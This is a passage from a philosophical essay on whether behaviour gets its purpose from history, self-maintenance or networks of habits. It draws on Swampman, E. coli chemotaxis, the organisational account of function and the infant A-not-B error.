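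These replies show that a strange verdict about a strange creature needn't refute a theory, but they don't give us a reason to think that history makes behaviour purposive. In every actual animal, a history of selection comes with a present organisation that makes the animal persist, adjust and stop when the outcome loses its value, just as whiteness came with usability in the toolmaker's first valley. We found out which of those mattered by considering stones that had one without the other. We can use Swampman in the same way, because he has the organisation without the history and still changes the bulb.

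Swampman might behave exactly as we do and still lack purposes because he has no history, so the usual objection, which appeals only to his behaviour, isn't enough. Davidson pointed out that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, although skin could be in exactly the same state for another reason, and purpose might depend on the past in the same way. But we rarely need to know whether a burn is sunburn to predict how it will heal, whereas we constantly use people's purposes to predict what they'll do next. We can predict that Swampman will look for another bulb by supposing that he wants light. If purpose is historical, this successful prediction rests on a false supposition.

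The two accounts of new goals also differ on what happens to Swampman next. If pressing switches works for him and he presses them more often as a result, he soon has a purpose on the prior-effect version, and he acquires functions in much the same way on Garson's theory. On Millikan's theory, his learning mechanism has no proper function, so what he learns can't derive a function from it. Both answers are uncomfortable, because the first has him acquire purposes within a few days without any change that he or his friends would notice, and the second leaves him without them even after years of learning.

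A frog that formed by accident in the same swamp would be a simpler case, because we can discuss it without a theory of belief. On the historical account, its first missed snap isn't a failure, because the frog has no history to set a standard for it. But if it misses every fly, it will starve, just as a frog with ancestors would.

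## A bacterium swimming towards sugar and the appeal to self-maintenance

Some enactivists think that behaviour gets its purpose from what an organism needs to stay alive, rather than from its past. A living thing falls apart unless it keeps making and repairing itself, so some conditions are good for it now and others are bad. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

### Runs and tumbles

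*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. After about a second, one or more filaments reverse and the bundle comes apart. The cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

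The cell's receptor proteins respond to the present concentration of sugar, while slower chemical changes in the same receptors reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, the cell is less likely to tumble, so although it doesn't steer towards the sugar, runs that happen to go that way last longer.

Suppose that a cell swims 0.02 mm a second and that every run goes either straight towards the sugar or straight away from it. Runs towards it last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last one second. One run of each kind takes the cell 0.03 mm forward and 0.02 mm back, a net gain of 0.01 mm. With two tumbles this takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell gets a millimetre closer to the sugar in about four and a half minutes. Biologists call this kind of movement chemotaxis.

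### A cell that has to keep producing itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce its components, and these components keep the network going and form a boundary around it. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together.

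Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson later used this idea to explain purpose. Abramova and Villalobos (2015) summarise Thompson's version, which they reject, in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*. In that version, everything a bacterium does reflects its "imperative to continue living", and a sugar molecule is food only because the bacterium needs it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these enactivists credit organisms with an "immanent teleology" because organisms generate norms by staying alive.

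Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis isn't enough for this. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, and a cell that is running out of energy goes on producing itself until it dies. By that standard it is doing as well as a thriving cell. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings according to whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive. When an adaptive system is close enough to those limits, it responds differently to changes that take it nearer to them and changes that take it further away, and counteracts the first kind. A cell that swam more vigorously as its energy fell, and so found food in time, would be adaptive in this sense.

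### Parts that maintain one another

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) developed a related theory, the organisational account, which derives functions and norms from a living system's current organisation. Its central notion is closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and survives it more or less unchanged, as a pipe channels water. Constraints form a closed set when they depend on one another for their upkeep. Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, say that a part has a function if and only if:

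1. it exerts a constraint that helps to maintain the system's organisation;
2. constraints exerted by that organisation help to maintain the part; and
3. the system realises closure.

An imaginary cell with two kinds of part, 100 transporters and 100 enzymes, can illustrate this. The transporters let in material that forms new enzymes, and the enzymes build new transporters. Every hour a fifth of each breaks down, but the enzymes build 20 transporters and the transporters let in enough material for 20 enzymes, so the numbers stay the same. A poison then stops the enzymes from working without damaging them.

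| Hours after the poison | Transporters | Enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 64 | 96 |
| 3 | 51 | 90 |
| 10 | 11 | 38 |

The poison only stops the enzymes working, but after ten hours most of them are gone, because they no longer build the transporters that the cell needs to make new enzymes. The poison is bad for this cell in a way that nothing is bad for a stone, and we can tell this without knowing where the cell came from.

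The water cycle is not closed in this sense. Rain fills the rivers, the rivers fill the sea, and the sea supplies vapour for more rain, but Mossio and Leonardo Bich deny that the cycle has a purpose, because outside conditions such as sunlight are enough to keep it going. The cell's transporters and enzymes, by contrast, help to create the conditions they need.

### A circle of causes and a circle of reasons

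Enzymes maintain transporters, which maintain enzymes. This is a circle of causes, but no event in it causes itself. The enzymes present at noon build transporters that are present at one o'clock, and those let in material for the enzymes present at two. Mossio and Saborido describe the heart and lungs in the same way. The heart maintains the lungs, which later maintain the heart, and this is a circle only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same heart.

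The explanation itself would be circular if it said that the bacterium swims towards sugar because sugar is good for it, and that sugar is good for it because it is trying to stay alive. This explains the purpose of swimming by a second purpose, staying alive, which it leaves unexplained. Thompson's word "imperative" suggests this reading. If the imperative is already an aim, the account starts with a purpose, as the prior-purpose version did.

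The organisational account can define closure, and identify which things help to sustain it, without first referring to goals. The calculation about the imaginary cell used rates of breakdown and production, and its result doesn't depend on any idea of purpose. We can also define the limits of what a cell can survive as the conditions beyond which it stops producing itself.

The fact that an activity keeps the cell going doesn't yet show that keeping going is the cell's goal. Mossio and Bich argue that we can legitimately regard the cell's conditions of existence as the goal of its activity because the cell helps to determine them. This isn't circular, but someone could accept every fact about the cell and still ask why persisting should be its goal and not just something it does. A candle flame also helps to sustain itself, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. Defenders of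 the account reply that a flame, unlike a cell, lacks different parts making different contributions. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why having such parts should turn an effect into a goal.

### Swimming towards useless chemicals

In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler published experiments on how *E. coli* detects the chemicals that attract it. He put a fine glass tube containing a chemical into a liquid full of bacteria and later counted how many had swum inside. The bacteria might have been responding to the benefit they got from a chemical, for example because extra energy from sugar changed how they swam.

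But Adler found that mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Normal bacteria swam towards fucose, a close chemical relative of galactose that they can hardly use, and ignored some chemicals that they metabolise readily. In 1972 Robert Mesibov and Adler found that two modified amino acids also attract the bacteria but give them almost no energy. Adler concluded that the bacteria have receptors for the chemicals themselves.

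The mutants go on swimming towards galactose even though they can't use it as food, rather like the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they wouldn't eat. The response also doesn't fit Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity very well, since the receptors detect galactose whether or not it is helping to keep the cell away from its limits. So we can't say that a bacterium's goal on each occasion is whatever will help to maintain it.

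An enactivist can reply that organisms make mistakes. The bacterium needs food, fucose isn't food, and so it has gone wrong by its own standard. This is plausible for an ordinary cell that sometimes swims towards fucose and sometimes towards galactose, because its swimming usually helps to maintain it. But a cell might spend its whole life in a dish where food is spread evenly and only fucose has a gradient. Chemotaxis would never help this cell. The cell needs food and fucose won't nourish it, but that doesn't make its swimming towards fucose a failed attempt to get food.

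The historical account explains this case easily. The cell's ancestors had the same receptors, and following them led to galactose often enough to help those ancestors survive. On this account, the cell is therefore seeking galactose, or food, and has found something else. A defender of the organisational account could reply that chemotaxis *would* help the cell if there were a gradient of galactose, but would then have to explain why that possible dish sets the standard for judging the cell's behaviour in the actual one. Nanay's modal theory raised a similar question about which possible situations count.

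We get another answer if we look at the last few seconds of the cell's history. A run towards fucose continues because it has already raised the concentration of fucose around the cell. On the prior-effect version, the goal of continuing the run could be more fucose, just as the goal of a rat's pressing could be the sweetness of saccharin. If that is the goal, the cell in the dish achieves it.

Adler's results also don't apply to every way bacteria find food. *E. coli* has another receptor, Aer, that responds to changes connected with the cell's own energy production. In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated bacteria whose metabolism directly controlled how often they tumbled. Such a bacterium can move towards a new food without a special receptor for it, and stops moving towards a chemical that it can no longer use. Present self-maintenance is a much better guide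 to what this bacterium is after than to what Adler's mutants were after.

### A donkey and the return of history

Much of what living things do contributes nothing to their own survival. Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, discuss donkey semen, which does nothing to maintain the donkey that produces it and so seems to have no function under the three conditions. The same seems true of the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon.

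Defenders of the organisational account had already answered that a parent and its offspring together make up a larger system that maintains itself. Semen helps to maintain this system, which in turn produces more semen. Artiga and Martínez think this answer makes the account historical, because it explains the semen of today's donkey by the fact that earlier semen helped its ancestors to reproduce. They add that hearts have also helped to maintain the line of donkeys, so there is no principled reason to explain the function of semen by the larger system and the function of hearts by the individual. If they are right, the organisational account explains both functions historically.

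They see a further difficulty in the idea of a part that contributes to its own upkeep. No particular quantity of semen does this, because it affects only later donkeys. For semen to maintain itself, one would have to treat the semen of many generations as a single scattered thing.

Mossio and Saborido reply that the larger system is a pattern in which certain constraints depend on others, not a series of donkeys, and that we have to leave out the order of events to describe it. We may need to watch for a while to recognise the pattern, but whether a part has a function doesn't depend on how long or how often it has done its job. They allow that something could have a function that it performed only once in the history of life. A part's contribution can also lie in the present or the future. The heart now maintains the same lungs that maintained it a second ago. They say they identify the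 scattered semen over time in the same way as a single animal's heart, by its place in the pattern.

This reply shows that the account doesn't have to appeal to a history of selection. But the process it describes still takes time, even if the description doesn't mention it. In the imaginary cell, the enzymes at two o'clock are there partly because of what enzymes did at noon. This is a history of effects, although it lasts two hours and belongs to the cell itself. The account differs from Millikan's theory in how much of the past matters. If a bacterium formed by accident, its parts would have no proper functions on Millikan's theory, but on the organisational account they would have functions within hours, or immediately if future contributions count.

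The larger system is also less strange in bacteria than in donkeys. When *E. coli* divides, each daughter cell receives some of its enzymes and receptors, so many of the same molecules go on working. It would be odd to say that these molecules maintained an individual until division and a lineage afterwards.

Failure remains harder to explain. Artiga and Martínez point out that if a part had to contribute now to have a function, a part that had stopped contributing would have no function to fail at. Mossio and Saborido say that failure can be explained without appealing to selection, and refer to later work by Saborido and Alvaro Moreno. Any such account needs a standard that still applies to a poisoned enzyme after it stops contributing, and the enzyme's earlier work is an obvious place to look for one.

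### Is the purpose only in the observer's description?

Maturana never accepted that living things have purposes. Abramova and Villalobos side with him against Thompson and against Hutto and Satne, and argue that a bacterium only appears to be directed at sugar.

They first ask what is special about responding to some things and not others, since water does this too, mixing with wine but not with oil. A bacterium may differ from water in staying the same thing through its interactions, but a metal bowl that rusts and keeps its shape does that too. If the difference is that a bacterium actively keeps itself going, flames and stars seem to qualify as well. Anyone who claims that purpose begins with life therefore has to explain why it doesn't begin earlier.

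Abramova and Villalobos then use an observation by the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A pendulum pulled to either side returns to the centre, and a medieval scientist might have said that it *seeks* the centre. We now explain its motion by gravity. Living things are stable in more complicated ways. They keep many connected variables within limits, and some of their feedback mechanisms adjust others. Unlike a thermostat, they also disintegrate if the flow of energy and matter stops. An animal short of water keeps changing what it does until it drinks, and we say that it went to the kitchen in order to drink. Abramova and Villalobos think this purpose is only how the behaviour looks to an observer. We have good reason to see it, just as people on Earth have good reason to see the Sun moving across the sky, but the behaviour is really a complex form of stability.

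If they are right, the bacterium's swimming has no purpose for history or self-maintenance to explain, and we would only need to explain why we see one.

The comparison with the Sun doesn't establish this. When astronomers found that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth every day, they contradicted what people had believed. Biologists have found that receptors and rotating filaments get the bacterium to sugar, but this is compatible with the claim that it is seeking sugar, unless seeking sugar would have to work in some other way.

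The observers' own directedness also needs explaining. When people describe an animal as thirsty, they do so on purpose, and their thoughts are directed at the animal. If directedness existed only where an observer ascribed it, the observer's own directedness would need another observer, and so on. Like the rule that every purpose comes from an earlier one, this regress has no base case. Abramova and Villalobos confine their claim to basic directedness and could say that language gives human observers a different kind. They would then have to explain how language produced it in creatures that had no directedness before.

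### The argument about biological agency

Fermín Fulda defends the agency of bacteria without claiming that they think. In a 2017 article he argued that people assume an agent must be able to think, which forces them to treat bacteria as either mere machines or little minds. He instead defines agency as a whole organism's ability to respond to what its surroundings offer or threaten. Bacteria have this ability to a modest degree, although they can't reflect on reasons. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* says that a scientific account of agency must find it a place among the causes of things and show that explanations can't do without it.

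Biologists who dislike such talk think it fails the second requirement. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, accept that organisms from bacteria to sequoias tend towards certain outcomes. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which past natural selection explains, and the kind found in creatures with complex nervous systems. They think these leave nothing for a general notion of agency to explain.

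DiFrisco and Gawne argue that it is circular to say a bacterium goes to the sugar because that is its goal if our only evidence for the goal is that it goes there. Persistence doesn't show that an outcome is a goal, because animals reliably end up dead from many different starting points without having death as their goal. We can't identify goals by what benefits the individual either. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards, while males kept away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne think we can call this behaviour adaptive only by comparing numbers of offspring.

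The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses them of a category error. He thinks agency is something to be explained, like photosynthesis, and not a rival to natural selection. Selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or which way the hare will turn. Calling hunger an adaptation likewise doesn't explain how hunger works. He also thinks we can detect a goal that an animal doesn't reach, because we can study the mechanisms that control the pursuit. His example of a virus pursuing a bacterium is a poor one, since such viruses drift and can't swim, but the point holds for *E. coli*. Adler could find out what controlled its swimming by changing the chemicals and the bacteria, much as Meehl's Martian found out what reinforced a rat.

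The two sides are closer than they sound on where goals come from. Ball writes that "evolution introduces goals", and DiFrisco and Gawne could hardly object to that. They disagree mainly about whether biologists learn anything by grouping the bacterium and the fox together as agents. DiFrisco still maintains in Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, which people traditionally apply to human behaviour. Bourrat and Barron (2026) see some practical value in explanations by goals in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, since these can be shorter than step-by-step explanations and can suggest hypotheses. Levin and Resnik (2026) also want to judge such descriptions in *Mind Everywhere* by whether scientists can test them and use them to make discoveries. None of this settles whether the bacterium has a goal, since a useful description can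 still be false.

Andrea Gambarotto and Mossio distinguish two attitudes among people who believe that organisms have purposes of their own. Defenders of the organisational account try to explain how an arrangement of parts produces purposiveness. Gambarotto and Mossio compare this to Kant's concern with how organisms fit into a mechanical world. Enactivists, like Hegel, start from the purposive organism and use it to explain agency and the mind, so they don't have to explain purposiveness away.

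Gambarotto and Mossio also hold that natural selection can't replace this kind of purpose, because selection can only work on organisms that are already struggling to exist. They are partly right, since selection needs things that last long enough to be copied, and living things must maintain themselves to last that long. But in the imaginary pond it made no difference whether the first frogs to snap were trying to catch anything. Selection presupposes the circle of causes in an organism, but not a purpose. Enactivists can avoid circularity either by treating purposiveness as basic, which leaves it unexplained, or by explaining it through closure, in which case they still have to show why keeping going counts as a goal.

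Even if they succeed, they can derive only a limited range of goals from staying alive. An infant who reaches for a toy won't die without it. Some enactivists therefore turn to her habits, which they suggest also maintain themselves.

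## An infant reaching to the wrong place and the pull of past behaviour

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described a hiding game that infants get wrong. An adult hides a toy at one place, A, while an infant watches, and the infant reaches there and finds it. After several rounds, the adult hides the toy at another place, B, again in full view, and makes the infant wait a few seconds before reaching. Infants between eight and twelve months old often reach to A again. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

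Piaget thought that these infants did not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. But the error depends on many details of the game. According to Barandiaran and Rama, the error requires a delay of about three seconds at eight months and five seconds at ten months, and infants usually stop making it at around twelve months. They make it more often if they have found the toy at A more times, and less often if they sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials. They rarely make it when researchers record where they look instead of where they reach.

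Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009), in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, used a version with no hidden toy. Two identical wooden objects stayed in view on a box. An experimenter picked one up, waved it, put it back and pushed the box within the infant's reach. The standard version of this task, with a three-second delay, produces the error in about 80% of infants aged eight to ten months. Clearfield and colleagues gave 108 nine-month-olds six trials with the object at A and then two with the object at B. The undersides of the objects, which the infants saw only during the waving, were plain brown, brightly patterned or fitted with flashing lights. Half the infants could reach immediately, and the rest had to wait three seconds. There were 18 infants in each group, and these are the shares of B trials on which they reached to A:

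| Underside of the objects | No delay | Three-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | 78% | 69% |
| Bright pattern | 39% | 81% |
| Flashing lights | 39% | 33% |

When the objects were plain brown, every infant allowed to reach immediately reached to A at least once, so forgetting the cue while waiting is not the only cause of the error. The delay made a clear difference only with the bright pattern. With flashing lights, most infants reached to B even after waiting.

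### Why reaching to A is a mistake

The infant reaches to A partly because she has reached there before. If the goal of a reach were just to go where earlier reaches went, she would have succeeded. The prior-effect version of the historical account does better, because it implies that she fails. Her earlier reaches led to a toy, so the goal of this one is also to get the toy, which is at B.

Barandiaran and Rama cite a 1978 experiment in which infants who had repeatedly found a toy at A moved to the opposite side of the table, which put B where A had been relative to their bodies. They kept reaching to the same side as before, now towards B, and found the toy. Since the same habit can make an infant fail in one seat and succeed in another, we can't call a reach a mistake without knowing what she was trying to get as well as where she reached.

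In the version without a hidden toy, the two objects are identical, so an infant who reaches to A gets just what she would have got at B. Clearfield and colleagues count this as an error because she hasn't followed the cue. But it isn't obvious that she has failed at anything she was trying to do, whereas an infant who searches for a hidden toy and finds an empty box has clearly failed to get it.

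### A memory competing with a cue

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explain the error by the ordinary processes of looking, planning, reaching and remembering, without appealing to what infants understand about objects. In their dynamic field model, each direction in which the infant could reach has a level of activation, *u*. In the version that Clearfield and colleagues use, it changes roughly as follows:

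τ × (rate of change of *u*) = −*u* + *h* + *s* + *m* + *g*.

Here τ determines how slowly activation changes, *h* is a negative resting level, *s* is the input from the present situation, *m* is the memory of earlier reaches and *g* is the influence of other directions. The term −*u* makes activation move towards the sum of the other terms. A direction influences others only when its activation is close to or above zero. Neighbouring directions then strengthen each other and suppress distant ones until only one peak of activation remains, and the infant reaches in its direction.

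We can see how the competition works by adding up the values that Clearfield and colleagues give, ignoring *g* and random fluctuations. Let *c* be what remains of the cue at B when the infant decides.

| Contribution to activation | Towards A | Towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Resting level | −12 | −12 |
| Objects in view | +2 | +2 |
| Box pushed within reach | +9 | +9 |
| Memory of reaches to A | +1 | 0 |
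| Remains of the cue | 0 | *c* |
| Total | 0 | *c* − 1 |

The pull towards B is stronger than the pull towards A only if more than one unit of the cue remains. The standard cue starts at 10. Suppose it halves every three-quarters of a second, and the infant takes a second and a half to decide once the box is within reach. Without a delay, 2.5 units remain and she reaches to B. After a three-second delay, only about 0.16 units remain, so she reaches to A because her memory of it, though small, lasts. A weak cue that starts at 4 falls to 1 by the time she decides, even without a delay, so she is as likely to reach to A as to B.

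A very strong cue of 17 raises activation at B to −12 + 2 + 17 = 7 while the experimenter is still waving the object. This is well above zero, so neighbouring directions start to strengthen one another and the peak can survive the delay. The model therefore predicted both unexpected results, that infants would make errors without a delay if the cue was weak and would avoid them after a delay if the cue was strong enough.

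In this model, the memory of A grows each time the infant reaches there, whether or not she gets anything. This is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise, that repeating a response strengthens its connection with the situation, than to his law of effect. That is a problem for the prior-effect version, which requires the toy to be part of why the behaviour recurs. A defender could answer that finding toys explains why the infant keeps reaching at all, and that repetition explains only why she reaches to A. This is plausible, since infants who lose interest in the toy stop playing. But then her goal and her reaching to A in particular are explained by different parts of her past.

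The model also includes no standard by which A is the wrong place. Dineva and Schöner (2017) describe the core of the task as a decision between two reaches, and the same process in the field produces either reach. The model can therefore explain why the infant reaches to A, but we need something else to explain why that reach is a mistake.

### A robot with nothing but habits

Enactivists who derive purpose from self-maintenance have had trouble explaining goals like the infant's. McGann complains in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose* that they offer no account of goals that covers social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance. One proposal is that habits maintain themselves somewhat as living things do. A path across a field stays clear because people walk on it, and people walk on it because it is clear.

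Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built this idea into a simulated robot. As the robot moves, its program records the state of its sensors and motors and how that state is changing. When the robot later enters a similar state, these records make its motors change as they did before and draw the robot towards states it has previously been in.

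Each record has a weight that determines how much the record influences the motors. The weight falls by 1 per unit of time and rises by up to 10 per unit of time while the robot is in or near the recorded state. A record can keep its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time in exactly that state. A new record loses about 85% of its influence if the robot stays away from that state for 1,000 units of time. So a pattern of behaviour lasts only if the robot keeps performing it.

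In one experiment, another program controlled a robot with two wheels and two light sensors for 100 units of time, making it either approach or avoid a light. After that, the robot's own records controlled it. Egbert and Barandiaran moved it to a random place every 50 units of time, but it continued to approach or avoid the light as it had in training. One robot that had learned to wiggle as it approached kept wiggling. These patterns continued long after the original records would have lost their influence without reinforcement.

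In another experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran gave an untrained robot 5,000 randomly generated records. It settled into several repeated patterns, including a rounded-square path around the light. Other robots that started with random records developed habits of staying away from the light. Some habits lasted indefinitely, while others gradually took the robot into new states where a different habit took over.

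The robot receives no rewards and gains nothing from being near or far from the light. Its habits persist because performing them strengthens the records that produce them. Such a habit recurs because each performance makes another more likely, so the prior-effect version implies that the habit's goal is its own repetition. This is rather like saying that Boorse's hose leaks in order to go on leaking. By that standard, the infant who reaches to A again has done what she was supposed to do.

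### From one habit to a network

Barandiaran and Rama accept that a simple habit has the goal of repeating itself, but they think this gives it only a very basic norm. A single habit, they write, "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". Egbert and Barandiaran had left open whether one habit was enough for genuine agency. Barandiaran and Rama now hold that norms in the full sense require a network of habits that depend on one another, much as the parts of a cell do.

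An infant's reaching depends on her ability to sit steadily and look at her target, and it also lets her practise both. One habit can therefore help or harm others, and Barandiaran and Rama say that it can be good or bad for the whole network of habits. They treat the continuation of this network as the agent's most general goal.

Barandiaran and Rama describe a more specific goal as a tension between the present situation and the conditions that would satisfy the goal, not as a habit in the network. When someone walks to the fridge for a snack, grabbing the snack will satisfy the goal, but the movement of grabbing isn't the goal. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling towards a valley on an elastic sheet. The ball changes the shape of the sheet as it moves, and when the agent reaches a goal, that valley disappears and others form. Without something like this, wherever behaviour ended up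 would count as its goal, so no behaviour could fail.

Goals also serve other goals. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in her favourite glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can get the drink from the fridge, a shop or a café, so if the fridge is empty, she tries the shop. If she can't find ginger ale anywhere, she may choose another drink, because drinking ginger ale was a way of feeling comfortable among friends. Similarly, the infant reaches to A to get the toy, and she wants the toy so she can play with it.

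### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Barandiaran and Rama propose three requirements for purposive behaviour and apply them to the infant.

The behaviour must begin as an attempt to reach the goal, or at least come under the goal's influence before it ends. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't necessarily walking in order to find it, though she does bend down in order to pick it up. Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant meets this requirement because she begins a search. They say younger babies don't make the error because they can't get to either place, but in 2006 Clearfield and other researchers reported that infants who had only recently learned to reach went correctly to B. These infants presumably had goals too, but not yet a habit of reaching stable enough to pull them back to A.

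The agent must also be able to adjust the behaviour while carrying it out, for example by compensating for a small disturbance or finding another way round an obstacle. Infants redirect a reach when its target suddenly moves, and they find different ways of getting down slopes and stairs. This is good evidence that they can adjust their behaviour to a goal. But Barandiaran and Rama found no study that put obstacles in the way of an infant searching in the A-not-B task, so they have to rely on evidence from other situations.

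Finally, the way the behaviour stops must depend on whether the agent has reached the goal. If she has, she should move on to something else; otherwise she should try again in a way that takes account of the failure, or turn to another goal that makes sense. Repeating an action can be sensible, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but someone who repeats it regardless of the result isn't acting for that goal. This requirement explains why the licking of Thorndike's cats looked less purposive than their pulling. The cats that licked did not immediately try again when the box stayed shut.

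The evidence that infants meet this last requirement is mixed. After searching in the wrong place they look at the adults more, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. But they often repeat the error on five to seven trials before getting it right, which could be blind repetition. It would help to know what they do immediately after finding nothing at A. Barandiaran and Rama found little published about this, though experimental psychologists have told them that infants sometimes go on to search at B. Researchers could test this by leaving both places within reach after a failed search. An infant who went to B would show that she was looking for the toy, while one who kept returning to A would give us much less reason to think so.

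### When the hand and the eyes disagree

Barandiaran and Rama describe the infant's error as incoordination. Her memory of earlier reaches draws her to A, while her memory of seeing the toy hidden at B draws her to B. She may even look towards B while her hand goes to A. The habit of reaching to A, which used to get her the toy, then conflicts with her goal of getting it.

This is a good description of what goes wrong, but a conflict between hand and eyes doesn't show which is mistaken. If the hand goes to A and the eyes to B, we could say that the eyes failed to follow the hand. We say the hand is wrong because the toy is at B and the infant wants the toy. Incoordination can explain how the error happens only once we know the goal, so it can't be what makes getting the toy the goal.

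Incoordination isn't necessary for error either. An infant might watch the adult hide the toy at B, forget, and then look and reach towards A at the same time. Her eyes and hand would be coordinated, but she still wouldn't find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama count a mismatch between means and ends as incoordination, so they could reply that her movements don't fit her goal. But something else would still have to explain the goal.

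They answer that a goal matters because of its place among other goals. Reaching to A mattered because it was a way of getting the toy, and getting the toy matters because it lets her play. Play in turn helps maintain the whole network of habits.

### Goals that support one another

Barandiaran and Rama say that habits both contribute to the goal of self-maintenance and define that goal, which sounds circular. Suppose that reaching has a goal because it serves play, play because it serves sitting, and sitting because it serves reaching. Then nothing determines whether any of them has a goal, as with the toolmaker's infinite series of earlier purposes.

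But an explanation can appeal to mutual support without being circular. Each stone in an arch stays up because the others do, and an engineer can explain this by calculating the forces on all of them. Likewise, psychologists could test whether infants who sit more steadily reach more often, and whether reaching improves their sitting, without assuming that either activity has a goal. If Barandiaran and Rama define the network by this kind of dependence, their account isn't circular.

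An arch doesn't aim to stay up, so why should a network of habits aim to continue? The same question arose about the bacterium. Barandiaran and Rama can point out that the infant's habits, unlike the arch's stones, grow stronger when she performs them and weaken when she doesn't, but this is also true of the simulated robot's habit of avoiding a light. A network has more parts than a single habit and can go wrong in more ways, but its continuation doesn't seem to become a goal just because its parts sustain one another.

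Even if continuation is a goal, it may not explain why this particular reach is a mistake. Missing the toy once hardly threatens an infant's habits. Following the 2006 study, Barandiaran and Rama mention that repeating an old reach may be a necessary and even beneficial stage in becoming more flexible. If so, reaching to A could help the network develop and still be the wrong way to get the toy. They allow for this by saying that the norms for an infant's present behaviour may differ from those for her development over months. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to derive the goal of getting the toy from the maintenance of the network.

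The drinker raises the opposite problem. His evenings at the bar, his friendships there and his way of dealing with worry may all depend on one another, so giving up drinking would destroy much of the network. If he decides to stop, drinking again would be a failure, however well it maintained his old habits. Barandiaran and Rama could appeal to a larger network that includes his health, his family and his wish to change. But if we choose the network by asking what he wants, we use his goals to identify the network that was supposed to explain them.

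The requirement about stopping better explains the infant's goal. If finding the toy would end her search, and finding an empty box makes her look elsewhere, her behaviour is directed at the toy. If she would be just as content to touch the box at A, it is directed at that place. We can discover this without deciding whether the toy helps to maintain her habits. The habits matter because they let her search, adjust and stop, but the toy's value doesn't have to come from the way they maintain themselves.

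### Does the network need a past?

Barandiaran and Rama present their account as an alternative to theories that ground norms in history, because it appeals to how an agent is organised now. Yet Egbert and Barandiaran emphasise that habits are historical. Their robot's present behaviour depends on where it has been, and its earlier habits limit which new ones it can form. An infant likewise acquires her network through months of looking, reaching and falling over.

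These claims are compatible if history explains how the network formed but doesn't determine what its norms are. Suppose we copied all the robot's records into a second robot and put it in the same place. The simulation is deterministic, so the second robot would do whatever the first did. Egbert and Barandiaran say that a habit includes its repeated performance as well as the stored records, so the copy might not have the habit immediately. But it would soon have it, without having been trained. The robots that began with random records also show that training isn't necessary.

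If an infant were formed by accident with the same nervous system as one who has just found a toy at A six times, she would also reach to A, find nothing there and perhaps turn to B. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, she would be looking for the toy and her first reach would be a mistake. A strict historical account, however, has to treat her as it treats Swampman.

The past seems to explain more in another of Barandiaran and Rama's examples, in which a migratory bird flies to a breeding ground where climate change has made breeding impossible. They use it to argue that a goal can guide behaviour even when nobody can reach it, and say the bird is still drawn to the "historically relevant location". But the bird does reach the location, so it has failed only if its goal was to breed there. If it would leave and look for a better site, its present dispositions show that it is looking for somewhere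 to breed. If it would return every spring whatever it found, only the past success of birds that flew there connects the journey with breeding.
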